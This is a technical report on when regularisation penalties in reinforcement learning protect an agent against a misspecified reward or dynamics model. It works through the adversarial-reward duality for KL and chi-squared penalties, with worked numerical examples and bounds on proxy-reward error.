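# When does a regulariser protect a decision-maker against a wrong model?

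## What is regularised, and what can be wrong with the model?

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the objective that a learning system optimises. In statistics, the penalty usually falls on complexity, such as large coefficients in a regression. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, it usually falls on behaviour, such as straying from a reference way of acting or acting too predictably. One claimed benefit of these penalties is that they protect an agent whose model of the world is wrong. How far they do so depends on the penalty and on which part of the model is wrong.

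In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained two simulated robot agents to push a puck to a goal across an empty surface, then tested them with a barrier they had no information about. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier. The other agent, which had earned a bonus for randomness during training, had learned many routes, some of which happened to go around the barrier.

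### The agent and its model

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, such as pushing a puck left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The reward r assigns a number to each state and action, such as 1 when the puck reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action. For example, a push might move the puck forward with probability 0.95 and let it slip with probability 0.05.

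A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, the reward, a starting distribution, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Occupancy is how often a policy visits each state or state-action pair, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to one. If γ = 0.9 and the agent spends the first step in one state and then stays in another forever, the first state has occupancy 0.1 and the second has 0.9. Occupancy is useful because the expected discounted reward is proportional to occupancy times reward, summed over all state-action pairs.

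### Distance from a reference

The reference policy π0 is the policy that the penalty pulls the agent towards. It can be uniform over actions or copied from human demonstrations. For language models, it is usually the model before training on rewards.

Take two actions, a uniform reference (0.5, 0.5) and a policy (0.9, 0.1). Three quantities describe how far the policy has moved, all with natural logarithms:

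- Entropy, −Σ π(a)·log π(a), measures randomness. It is 0.325 for this policy and 0.693 for the uniform one.
- KL divergence, Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π0(a)), is the expected log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first. Here it is 0.368.
- Chi-squared divergence is the variance, under the reference, of the ratio π(a)/π0(a). The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so the variance is 0.64.

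The first two are closely related, since 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy differ only by a constant, so they yield the same optimal policy.

KL and chi-squared can differ greatly, though, because chi-squared penalises making a rare action common much more heavily. Suppose the reference takes some action once in a thousand times and the policy takes it once in ten. The KL divergence is 0.367, almost the same as before, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 0.64 to 9.8.

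The order of the arguments matters too. If the policy assigns zero probability to the second action in the first example, KL(π, π0) is 0.693, whereas KL(π0, π) is infinite.

### The regularised objective

In the simplest setting the agent acts once. It chooses π to maximise

E_π[r(a)] − τ·KL(π, π0)

where the penalty weight τ sets the exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference. The solution has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity (2026)* contains a short derivation. Attach a multiplier λ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(a), and set the result to zero:

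r(a) − τ·(log(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Only the reward and the log-ratio vary from action to action. Solving for π(a) and collecting the rest into a constant gives

π(a) ∝ π0(a)·exp(r(a)/τ)

The agent starts from the reference and multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0 and the reference is uniform. The agent takes the better action with probability 0.99995 at τ = 0.1, 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.525 at τ = 10. The result also depends heavily on the reference. If π0 gives the better action a probability of only 0.01, the agent still takes it less than 3% of the time at τ = 1.

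As τ goes to infinity, the policy returns to the reference policy π0. As τ goes to zero, it concentrates on the best actions, splitting probability among tied actions in proportion to their probabilities under π0. But an action with zero reference probability stays at zero however good it is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for language models. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives a continuous example. The action is any number between 0 and 1, and only exactly one-half earns a reward. A uniform reference gives that point probability zero, so the regularised agent earns nothing even as τ goes to zero.

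When the agent acts repeatedly, the penalty applies in every state it visits. The solution keeps its form, but a long-run value q(s, a) replaces the immediate reward. That value is the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of τ·log Σ π0(a)·exp(q(s, a)/τ) in the next state, which is a softened maximum over the actions available there.

Even if the penalty protects the agent against a wrong model, it lowers the agent's average reward when the model is right. At τ = 1 the agent earns 0.73 on average, whereas an unregularised agent would earn 1.

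Notation varies across this literature. In this report, τ always multiplies the penalty, so a larger τ means stronger regularisation. Jhaveri and colleagues use τ the same way. Eysenbach and Levine write α for the weight on entropy, while Ortega, Braun and colleagues write α for its inverse in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). Language-model papers mostly write β for the weight, but β is the inverse in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022), as is η in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026).

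Papers differ in how they name and scale the penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues call KL(π, π0) the "forward" divergence, but *ARMOR (2026)*, a paper on training language models, calls the same quantity "reverse". Chi-squared sometimes includes an extra factor of one-half.

### Three ways to be wrong

The nominal model is the reward, dynamics or data distribution the agent trained on. Misspecification is any difference between this model and the environment the agent meets.

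The reward may be wrong. Designers can seldom write down what they want, so the agent optimises a proxy reward in place of the true one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, the proxy is a model trained on people's preferences between answers. If it gives a score of 5 to an answer worth 3, the proxy error is +2. Positive errors are the harmful ones, because an optimiser selects for high scores and some scores are high only by mistake.

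The dynamics may be wrong. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) starts from the common experience that policies trained in simulation fail on real machines, where small deviations can accumulate into large failures. The barrier in the puck experiment is also a change in dynamics, because the same push no longer moves the puck the same way. A modeller could also describe the barrier as a change of reward that penalises collisions. This choice matters because a guarantee against altered rewards need not cover altered dynamics.

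The test data may also differ from the training data. This is the usual worry for predictors, whose outputs typically do not affect later inputs. A vision system that learned to locate pucks in a bright laboratory may do badly in a dim warehouse. Even without such a shift, a finite sample differs from the population it came from. Different fields have their own names for the resulting disappointment, including "overfitting" and "the optimizer's curse" (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

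One of these errors can cause another. A language model that drifts far from its reference produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and this shift in the data causes errors in the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as a statistical reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the language model's answers close to the reward model's training data.

### Worst case, average case and risk

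To hedge against misspecification directly, one can choose the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over M in U of J(π, M)

Here J(π, M) is the expected reward of policy π in environment M, and the uncertainty set U contains the environments over which the worst case is taken. Kim and Sreenath, for example, include all dynamics whose KL divergence from the nominal dynamics is at most ε for every state and action. Setting ε = 0 leaves only the nominal model, while a very large ε makes the agent prepare for implausible environments and earn little reward in the real one. The same construction for predictors is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), with data distributions in place of environments and expected loss in place of reward.

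A theorem connects regularisation to the worst case: many policy penalties equal a minimum over altered rewards, even though the regularised objective contains no explicit worst case.

The robust objective is easy to confuse with two other forms of caution. Suppose the direct route to a goal earns 10 if it is clear and 0 if something blocks it, while a detour always earns 6.

| Rule | Chance that the direct route is blocked | Direct | Detour | Choice |
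|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | known, 0.3 | 7 | 6 | direct |
| Risk aversion (expected square root of reward) | known, 0.3 | 2.21 | 2.45 | detour |
| Average over environments | spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | direct |
| Worst case | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 6 | detour |
| Worst case, smaller set | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.35 | 6.5 | 6 | direct |

Domain randomisation trains an agent to maximise its mean return across environments in which the designer varies masses, frictions or obstacles. *RRLS (2024)*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, points out that this does not optimise worst-case performance. An agent can do well on average and still fail completely in the variant it later meets.

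Risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes under known odds. The risk-averse agent in the table takes the detour even though its probability is exactly right. The robust agent guards against an error in the odds. It does not mind variability itself, and in the last row it accepts a gamble that the risk-averse agent refuses.

People also seem to treat the two differently. Ortega and colleagues recount Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with two boxes of black and white balls, one in known proportions and the other in unknown proportions. Most people bet on the known box when black wins, and most still bet on it when white wins instead. No single guess about the unknown box explains both choices, because if it has a smaller share of black balls than the known box, it has a larger share of white ones.

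Distaste for risk and distrust of a model are harder to tell apart in the mathematics. Kuhn and colleagues describe a classical result that every "coherent" risk measure equals a worst-case expectation over a particular set of distributions. The same formula can therefore express either attitude, so one has to check which model errors a given set includes.

Economists draw finer distinctions. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) separates risk from ambiguity, where the decision-maker does not know which of several models is right, and both from misspecification, where every model on the list may be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) adopts the same three categories. The broader sense of misspecification above also includes picking the wrong model from a list that contains the right one.

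### Other reasons to regularise

Most people who add a penalty probably do so for reasons other than protection against a wrong model. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (Lakhani and Pienaar, 2025) reviews the more common reasons. A penalty on squared weights keeps a flexible model from memorising its training data. An entropy bonus keeps an agent trying different actions, so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre policy. Trust-region methods penalise or limit the KL divergence between successive policies, so that no single update destroys what the agent has learned. Because the reference for each update is the agent's own previous policy, small changes can accumulate, and this kind of regularisation need not keep the final policy close to any fixed policy.

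Other reasons to regularise are more theoretical. Ortega and colleagues interpret the KL term as a measure of the deliberation a choice requires, for an agent that cannot inspect every option and instead samples from its prior habits until it finds one that is good enough. Jhaveri and colleagues value the penalty because it makes the optimal policy unique, whereas an unregularised problem may have many.

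These benefits complicate the evidence, because a penalty can improve results even when nothing is wrong with the model. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, using a grid of 25 squares with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. They computed the direction of improvement exactly, from the true dynamics and rewards, but about a quarter of starting points still led the agent to an inferior policy. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none did, because the bonus made the optimisation problem easier to solve. An experiment on robustness therefore has to test the agent in a changed environment and rule out that the regularised agent simply learned the original task better.

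## How does a penalty on the policy amount to an adversary who changes the rewards?

A penalty on the policy protects against errors in the reward because, for every policy π, the regularised objective E_π[r(a)] − τ·KL(π, π0) equals the lowest expected reward that an imaginary adversary could cause by altering the rewards within a fixed budget. An agent that maximises this objective therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward under those alterations. The penalty can also make training easier, but that is a separate effect.

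The derivation takes a few lines of convex analysis. The reader can check each step on an example from Brekelmans and colleagues, which has a single choice between two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8, and a uniform reference policy.

### Writing the penalty as a maximum

The convex conjugate of a function f is f*(y) = max over x of (x·y − f(x)). For f(x) = x², the maximum lies at x = y/2, so f*(y) = y²/4. The line of slope y that just touches the graph of f crosses the vertical axis at −f*(y).

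If f is convex (and has no jumps), taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function:

f(x) = max over y of (x·y − f*(y))

This works because a convex curve is, at every point, equal to the highest of its tangent lines. For the curve x² at x = 3, the tangent with slope 6 gives 18 − 9 = 9, the true value, while the tangents with slopes 4 and 8 both give 8. The value 9 is therefore the largest that any choice of slope can give. In the regularised objective, the adversary chooses the slopes, which are changes to the rewards.

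To apply this to the KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues write it in a slightly longer form:

D(π) = τ·Σ [π(a)·log(π(a)/π0(a)) − π(a) + π0(a)]

The last two terms cancel when both policies sum to one, which leaves τ·KL(π, π0). Their purpose is to let each π(a) vary freely while one computes the conjugate. Call the variable paired with π(a) Δr(a). The conjugate is the maximum over π of Σ π(a)·Δr(a) − D(π). Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a) = π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ), and substituting this back gives

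D*(Δr) = τ·(Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) − 1)

Taking the conjugate a second time recovers the penalty:

τ·KL(π, π0) = max over Δr of [Σ π(a)·Δr(a) − D*(Δr)]

### The adversary's budget and best move

The agent subtracts the penalty from its expected reward, and the minus sign turns the maximum over Δr into a minimum. The agent's problem becomes

max over π, min over Δr of Σ π(a)·(r(a) − Δr(a)) + τ·(Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) − 1)

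Ortega and Lee, in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), interpret an expression of this kind as a game. The agent commits to a policy, then the adversary sees it and subtracts Δr(a) from the reward for each action a, where a negative Δr(a) is an increase. The last term penalises the adversary and adds the same amount to the agent's objective. This amount rises exponentially with the size of a subtraction, and fastest for actions that the reference takes often.

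Suppose τ = 1 and the agent plays the example's optimal policy, (0.574, 0.426). If the adversary subtracts 0.5 from both rewards, the agent loses 0.5 but gains 0.649 from the charge. If the adversary subtracts 0.5 from the better action's reward and adds 0.5 to the worse one's, the agent loses 0.074 and gains 0.128. In both cases the adversary overreaches, and the agent ends up better off than if the adversary had done nothing.

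To find the best move, differentiate with respect to Δr(a) and set the result to zero:

Δr(a) = τ·log(π(a)/π0(a))

So the adversary lowers the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for actions that the agent takes less often. In the example, it subtracts 0.139 from the better action's reward and adds 0.161 to the worse one's. The charge is then zero, because exp(0.139) = 1.149 and exp(−0.161) = 0.851 average to 1. The agent's expected reward falls from 0.972 to 0.961, and this drop of 0.011 equals the KL penalty.

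Brekelmans and colleagues show that a hard limit can replace the charge:

Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

Any move within this limit has a charge of zero or less. The agent's expected altered reward is therefore at least as large as that reward plus the charge, which in turn cannot fall below the regularised objective. The adversary's best move attains this bound and sits exactly on the limit. Hence, for every policy,

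E_π[r(a)] − τ·KL(π, π0) = min over Δr within the limit of E_π[r(a) − Δr(a)]

The right-hand side is the worst case over an uncertainty set of reward functions. An agent whose regularised objective is 0.961 will receive a reward of at least 0.961 on average under every altered reward function in the set. This guarantee may not cover the errors that designers actually make, because those errors may fall outside the set.

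### Why the agent ends up indifferent

At τ = 1, the adversary's best move changes the rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 to 0.961 each. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy is (0.953, 0.047). The adversary subtracts 0.064 from the better action's reward and adds 0.236 to the worse action's, so both become 1.036.

The coincidence follows from the closed form of the optimal policy, π(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ π0(a)·exp(r(a)/τ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives τ·log(π(a)/π0(a)) = r(a) − τ·log Z. The left side is Δr(a), the amount the adversary subtracts, so the altered reward r(a) − Δr(a) is τ·log Z for every action. This value is also the maximum of the regularised objective. Economists would call it a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the agent values as much as the choice it faces.

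Other policies do not produce equal altered rewards. At τ = 1:

| Policy | Expected reward | Adversary subtracts | Altered rewards | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.950 | 0, 0 | 1.1, 0.8 | 0.950 |
| (0.574, 0.426) | 0.972 | 0.139, −0.161 | 0.961, 0.961 | 0.961 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.070 | 0.588, −1.609 | 0.512, 2.409 | 0.702 |
| (1, 0) | 1.100 | 0.693, −∞ | 0.407, +∞ | 0.407 |

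An agent that plays (0.9, 0.1) faces altered rewards of 0.512 and 2.409, so it would do better to shift probability to the second action. As it does, the adversary moves the rewards closer together, and the agent has reason to keep shifting until they are equal. Ortega and Lee identify this point as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock loses to paper, but an opponent can't exploit a player who picks each move at random with equal probability.

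Ortega and Lee's proof also shows why the agent never gives an action zero probability. If it did, the adversary could raise that action's reward without limit, because the agent would never collect it. Raising it would free some of the adversary's budget to subtract more from the rewards of other actions. But the agent would want to take an action with an unlimited reward, so dropping it cannot have been optimal.

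The guarantee is modest because the regularised agent does not earn more under every alteration of the rewards. If the rewards changed to 0.961 for both actions, the actions would be equally good, and an unregularised agent that always takes the first would earn the same 0.961 as the regularised agent. The regularised policy earns more only when each policy faces its own worst case, where it earns 0.961 and the unregularised policy earns 0.407. The guarantee is useful to a designer who does not know which alteration to expect.

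### Many steps

When the agent acts repeatedly, its occupancy replaces the one-shot policy, and the adversary chooses an amount Δr(s, a) to subtract from the reward for each state and action. Within each state, the adversary's best choice has the same form as in the one-shot case, τ·log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)).

The optimal policy again makes this quantity simple. Let q(s, a) be the long-run value of an action, as before, and let V(s) = τ·log Σ π0(a|s)·exp(q(s, a)/τ) be the value of the state. The optimal policy is π0(a|s)·exp((q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), so

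Δr(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s)

In reinforcement learning, the difference between an action's value and the state's overall value is called the action's advantage. The adversary subtracts exactly this advantage from the immediate reward, even when the benefit comes from later rewards.

Suppose the agent has a choice to make before it reaches the two actions. It can stop and collect 0.5, or continue for no immediate reward and face the actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 one step later. With γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and a uniform reference throughout, stopping has a long-run value of 0.5 and continuing has 0.9 × 0.961 = 0.865, which makes the value of the state 0.699. The adversary raises the reward for stopping from 0.5 to 0.699 and lowers the reward for continuing from 0 to −0.166. Continuing is then worth −0.166 + 0.865 = 0.699, the same as stopping, so the agent is again indifferent.

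Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, write the altered reward directly in terms of state values:

r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. They also prove that the regularised policy is an optimal policy for the worst-case reward, in the ordinary sense of maximising expected reward without any penalty. This sounds stronger than it is. As a step in one of their own proofs shows, every policy earns the same total under a reward of this form, so every policy is optimal for it.

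Rearranging the indifference condition gives an equation that links the policy, the rewards and the values of neighbouring states. Researchers had already used this equation, under the name "path consistency", to train agents. Brekelmans and colleagues use it to check whether a trained policy is optimal. If it is, the altered long-run values of all the actions in a state should be equal.

Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent with three different penalty weights in a grid world, a small map on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent received +5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping into water, and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. They then coloured each move by how much the adversary subtracted from its reward. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary reduced the reward for moving right, towards the goal, and raised the reward for moving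 up or down towards the water.

With the largest penalty weight, the agent could withstand large changes to the rewards, but its regularised objective was low. With the smallest, the adversary was weak and the agent behaved almost like an unregularised one. The path consistency check confirmed that each policy was optimal and that the adversary had made the agent indifferent between actions in every state. These pictures illustrate the theorem but are not evidence about performance, because Brekelmans and colleagues did not test the agents in worlds with altered rewards.

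### How the result developed

Statisticians studied a version of this game before reinforcement learning researchers did. In 2004, Grünwald and Dawid showed that choosing the distribution with the most entropy amounts to playing against a forecaster. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) restate the result in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*. One player picks a distribution p over outcomes. The forecaster sees p, announces probabilities q, and incurs a loss of −log q(x) when outcome x occurs. The forecaster minimises its expected loss by announcing p itself, and the expected loss is then the entropy of p. The first player wants this loss to be large, so it picks the distribution with the most entropy.

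The only rewards in this game are the forecaster's payments. Ortega and Lee's game includes separate rewards and allows any reference policy. They developed it to explain why agents with limited capacity to deliberate act at random, a question from the study of bounded rationality. They analyse only a single step, arguing that one can treat a whole plan as one choice. They scale the adversary's charge differently, so their subtractions differ from the ones above by the constant τ·log τ for every action.

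The 2019 paper by Eysenbach and Levine extended the game to many steps for agents with an entropy bonus. In their version, the adversary chooses any policy q and adds −log q(a|s) to each reward. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the most damaging q is (0.731, 0.269), which raises both rewards to 2.31. The increase comes from using entropy in place of KL, and it affects which errors the guarantee covers.

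Eysenbach and Levine also checked the theorem numerically on ten bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each problem had five options, and the agent saw only a noisy reward for the option it chose. The entropy-regularised agent converged to the policy with the best worst case. Fictitious play, a classical method in which each player responds to the other's past behaviour, did not, and came close only when it also saw the rewards of the options it had not chosen. This suggests that a designer who wants to solve this particular game can solve an ordinary regularised problem instead.

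Husain and colleagues then removed the restriction to entropy. Their theorem covers any concave function of the occupancy, with expected reward minus a convex penalty as the main case. The proof replaces the objective with its double conjugate and then uses a minimax theorem to exchange the order of the maximum and the minimum. This gives an adversary who changes the rewards to make the best achievable reward as small as possible, but is penalised for moving away from the original reward.

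The theorem applies even when there is no original reward. In imitation learning, the agent tries to match an expert's behaviour, and the penalty measures how far its occupancy is from the expert's. The adversary then chooses the entire reward. It tries to make the agent's best achievable reward low, but its own objective includes a penalty unless the reward is high where the expert goes.

In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine restated the reward theorem with an explicit budget for the adversary. They described the result as a simple extension of work by Grünwald and Dawid and later by Ziebart and colleagues, and used it as a step towards a theorem about altered dynamics. A year later, Brekelmans and colleagues combined these lines of work. They gave the adversary's best move against any policy, optimal or not, and extended Ortega and Lee's indifference condition to problems with many steps.

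### Other penalties, other adversaries

The same derivation works for penalties other than KL, but it gives a different adversary. Ortega and Lee point out that with no penalty, the adversary has no power to change the rewards. They also apply the method to portfolio theory, where an investor gives up some expected return to reduce variance. The variance penalty is quadratic in the amounts invested, and it corresponds to an adversary who faces a quadratic penalty for reducing the returns.

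Brekelmans and colleagues work out a family called the α-divergences, which includes KL and, up to a factor of one-half, chi-squared. If the penalty is τ/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the adversary's best move is

Δr(a) = τ·(π(a)/π0(a) − 1) − (τ/2)·χ²(π, π0)

The subtraction now grows in proportion to the probability ratio, whereas under KL it grows with the ratio's logarithm. The formula gives a finite number for an action with zero probability, so the agent may drop actions. In the two-action example at τ = 0.1, the optimal policy always takes the first action. The adversary subtracts 0.05 from that action's reward and adds 0.15 to the other's, which leaves 1.05 and 0.95. The agent still prefers the first action, because it must be indifferent only among the actions it takes.

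One can also work backwards from a set of reward errors to the penalty that protects against them. The penalty on a policy is the largest expected loss that any error in the set could cause. Derman, Geist and Mannor derived this result in 2021, and *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) restates their theorem.

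The penalty's effect depends on which reward errors are allowed. If each reward may be too high by up to 0.1, independently of the others, the largest loss is 0.1 for every policy, so the penalty is constant and does not change the agent's behaviour. If instead the squared errors may sum to at most 0.01, the agent has a reason to randomise, because the largest loss is 0.1·√(Σ π(a)²), which is 0.1 for a policy that always takes one action and 0.071 for an even split between two.

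Jiralerspong and colleagues start from a penalty and derive the set of reward changes available to the adversary, in what is probably the cleanest general statement so far. For any convex penalty Ω on the policy in a state, with its conjugate Ω* taken over policies that sum to one, the regularised value equals the worst-case value when the adversary can subtract any Δr with Ω*(Δr) ≤ 0 from the rewards. This holds in every state and for every policy, whereas Husain and colleagues' theorem equates the two problems only at their optimum.

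The proof uses the fact that subtracting an extra constant c from every action's reward lowers the agent's expected reward by exactly c, since its probabilities sum to one, and raises Ω* by exactly c. An adversary whose Ω*(Δr) is above zero can therefore add the excess back to every action's reward, which meets the limit Ω*(Δr) ≤ 0 and leaves the sum of the agent's expected reward and Ω*(Δr) unchanged. For KL, this limit becomes τ·log Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 0, as derived above.

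In this version, each state has its own set of rewards, and that set does not depend on the policy. Standard methods for robust planning assume such sets because they let a planner find the worst case one state at a time. In Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 version, the budget is an average over the states that the agent visits, so the set changes with the policy.

Jiralerspong and colleagues developed the theorem for systems that design molecules and proteins piece by piece. A learned model scores each finished design, but its score may differ from laboratory measurements. The researchers treat this proxy error as a sum of small errors, one for each piece added, and the penalty at each step guards against the error from that step.

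The most recent generalisation, *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026), places the policy penalty in a wider family of cautious and optimistic rules. It starts from the average (1/β)·log E[exp(β·Z)], where Z is an uncertain reward. For rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 with equal weights, this average is 0.864 at β = −10, 0.95 as β approaches 0, and 1.036 at β = 10. It approaches the minimum reward as β goes to minus infinity and the maximum as β goes to plus infinity.

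An agent that plans ahead averages twice at each step, once over its own actions and once over the next states. Rosas and colleagues give each average its own β. Setting β to 1/τ for actions and 0 for next states yields the KL-regularised agent. With an infinite β for actions and a negative β for next states, the agent picks the best action but is averse to risk in the dynamics. One can move such a nonlinear average into the reward as a penalty. They call this "assessment duality" and cite the reward-robustness theorems as instances of it.

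Rosas and colleagues describe two other dualities. One exchanges probabilities with rewards, and the other exchanges nonlinear averages with distorted probabilities. They say all three dualities were already known separately, and that their contribution is to derive them from one framework. The framework also shows that the KL penalty acts on the average over actions and leaves the average over next states as an ordinary expectation.

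## Which errors in the reward does the guarantee cover?

The guarantee holds for every true reward that the adversary could have produced within its budget. A designer's mistakes may exceed that budget, but the duality still bounds how much the guarantee weakens for an error of any shape. The bound depends on the distribution of the proxy error under the reference policy. Rare, large errors can weaken the guarantee substantially even when the average error is small.

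### A bound for any error

Write e(a) for the proxy error of action a, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The adversary could subtract any Δr that satisfies E_π0[exp(Δr/τ)] ≤ 1, where E_π0 is the average over the reference policy's actions. An actual error may break this limit, but subtracting a constant from it restores the limit exactly. The constant is

c = τ·log E_π0[exp(e/τ)]

The guarantee then applies to the shifted error e − c:

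E_π[r − e + c] ≥ E_π[r] − τ·KL(π, π0)

Since r − e is the true reward, moving c to the other side gives

E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[proxy reward] − τ·KL(π, π0) − τ·log E_π0[exp(e/τ)]

This inequality follows from the conjugate that Brekelmans and colleagues use to derive the adversary's limit. It holds for every policy, optimal or not. It also holds for every positive τ, including values not used in training, so one can pick the τ that gives the best bound for a particular policy.

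The last term is the loss due to the error. It lies between the average error under the reference policy and the largest error on any action that policy takes. It approaches the average as τ grows and the maximum as τ shrinks. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the loss is m + σ²/(2τ). With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 5 at τ = 0.1.

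### The plainest mistake falls outside the set

If the cost is zero or less, the true reward lies in the adversary's set and the guarantee holds in full. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the cost is never smaller than the average error under the reference policy. This makes the condition demanding, because the set contains only rewards under which the reference policy does at least as well as it does under the proxy.

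That excludes a proxy that overrates one action and is right about the rest. Take the two actions with proxy rewards 1.1 and 0.8, a uniform reference and τ = 1, and suppose the first action's true reward is 0.6. The regularised policy takes that action with probability 0.574 and earns 0.685, well below the regularised objective's value of 0.961 under the proxy. The bound subtracts 0.281 for this error, giving 0.961 − 0.281 = 0.680, slightly below what the agent earns.

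Adding some constant to every true reward will bring any bounded error into the set, so the size of that constant is more informative than whether the error is inside the set. For example, adding 0.281 to true rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.881 and 1.081, which is exactly on the adversary's limit. This shift changes the value that the agent can count on, but the second action is still better by 0.2, and the best policy stays the same.

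A designer deciding whether to optimise at all would naturally compare the regularised agent with the reference policy. In this example the reference policy earns 0.7, the regularised agent 0.685 and an unregularised agent 0.6. The penalty prevents most of the loss, but the designer would do slightly better by not optimising.

Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for this pair of proxy rewards. At τ = 10 its boundary is nearly a straight line, because the constraint then depends almost entirely on the average error. As τ shrinks, the set approaches a rectangle in which neither reward may fall. For example, if the first reward drops by 0.5, the second must rise by at least 0.53 at τ = 10 and by 1.05 at τ = 1 to keep the pair in the set. At τ = 0.1 no rise is large enough, because the reward for an action can never fall by more than τ·log(1/π0(a)), which is 0.069 at this τ.

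### Rare errors and long episodes

Suppose that every action is worth 0, but the proxy gives a reward of 10 to one action, which the reference takes once in 1,000 times. The average error under the reference is only 0.01. At τ = 10, the exponentially weighted error, τ log E[exp(error/τ)], is 0.017, and the regularised agent takes the overrated action 0.27% of the time. At τ = 1, the weighted error is 3.14, and the agent takes that action 96% of the time.

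The overrated action begins to dominate the average once its reference probability multiplied by exp(10/τ) exceeds 1. This happens when the error, here 10, is larger than τ·log(1/π0(a)), or about 6.9τ for an action with probability 0.001. So a penalty that looks effective at one value of τ can fail almost completely after a moderate reduction in τ.

Such an error is also hard to find in advance. A designer who checks 100 actions from the reference policy against their true rewards has about a 90% chance of seeing no error. The designer would then estimate the cost as zero, when it is actually 3.14 at τ = 1.

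When the agent acts repeatedly, one can apply the bound within each state and average over the states that the trained agent visits. A proxy that is accurate in every state the reference policy visits may still be badly wrong in states that only the trained agent reaches.

One can also treat a whole episode as a single action. The KL divergences then add up over the steps, e becomes the total error of the episode, and only episodes that the reference policy could produce matter. Correlations between errors also matter in this version. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and under the reference policy the error at each step is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. At τ = 1, the total loss is 0.50 if the errors are independent and 9.3 if all the errors in an episode share the same sign.

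### What other penalties require

With a KL penalty, the guarantee is useful only if the average of exp(e/τ) is modest. For some heavy-tailed errors, this average is infinite at every τ, so the bound is useless. Other penalties give useful guarantees under weaker conditions on the error.

For chi-squared, the difference between the policy's average error and the reference's is the covariance, under the reference, between the error and the probability ratio π(a)/π0(a). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

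E_π[e] ≤ E_π0[e] + √(χ²(π, π0)·Var_π0(e))

With a penalty of τ/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the guarantee covers any error with finite variance under the reference. The loss from the error is at most its mean plus Var_π0(e)/(2τ). For normally distributed errors, this bound equals the one under a KL penalty. For the error of 10 that occurs once in 1,000 times under the reference, the bound at τ = 1 is 0.06, compared with 3.14 under KL.

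A third option is to cap the probability ratio, so that the agent takes no action more than, say, twice as often as the reference does. If errors are never negative, the agent's average error is then at most twice the reference's. The only other requirement is that the reference's average error is small.

The table gives the largest expected error a policy can have under each restriction. The proxy overrates one action and is right about all the others.

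| Restriction on the policy | Error of 10, once in 1,000 | Error of 10, once in a million | Error of 10,000, once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 | 2.2 | 0.95 | 951 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Probability ratio of at most 2 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

The first and last columns have the same average error under the reference, 0.01, but only the ratio cap gives the same result in both. Under KL, making an error of size 10 a thousand times rarer reduces the possible harm by only slightly more than half.

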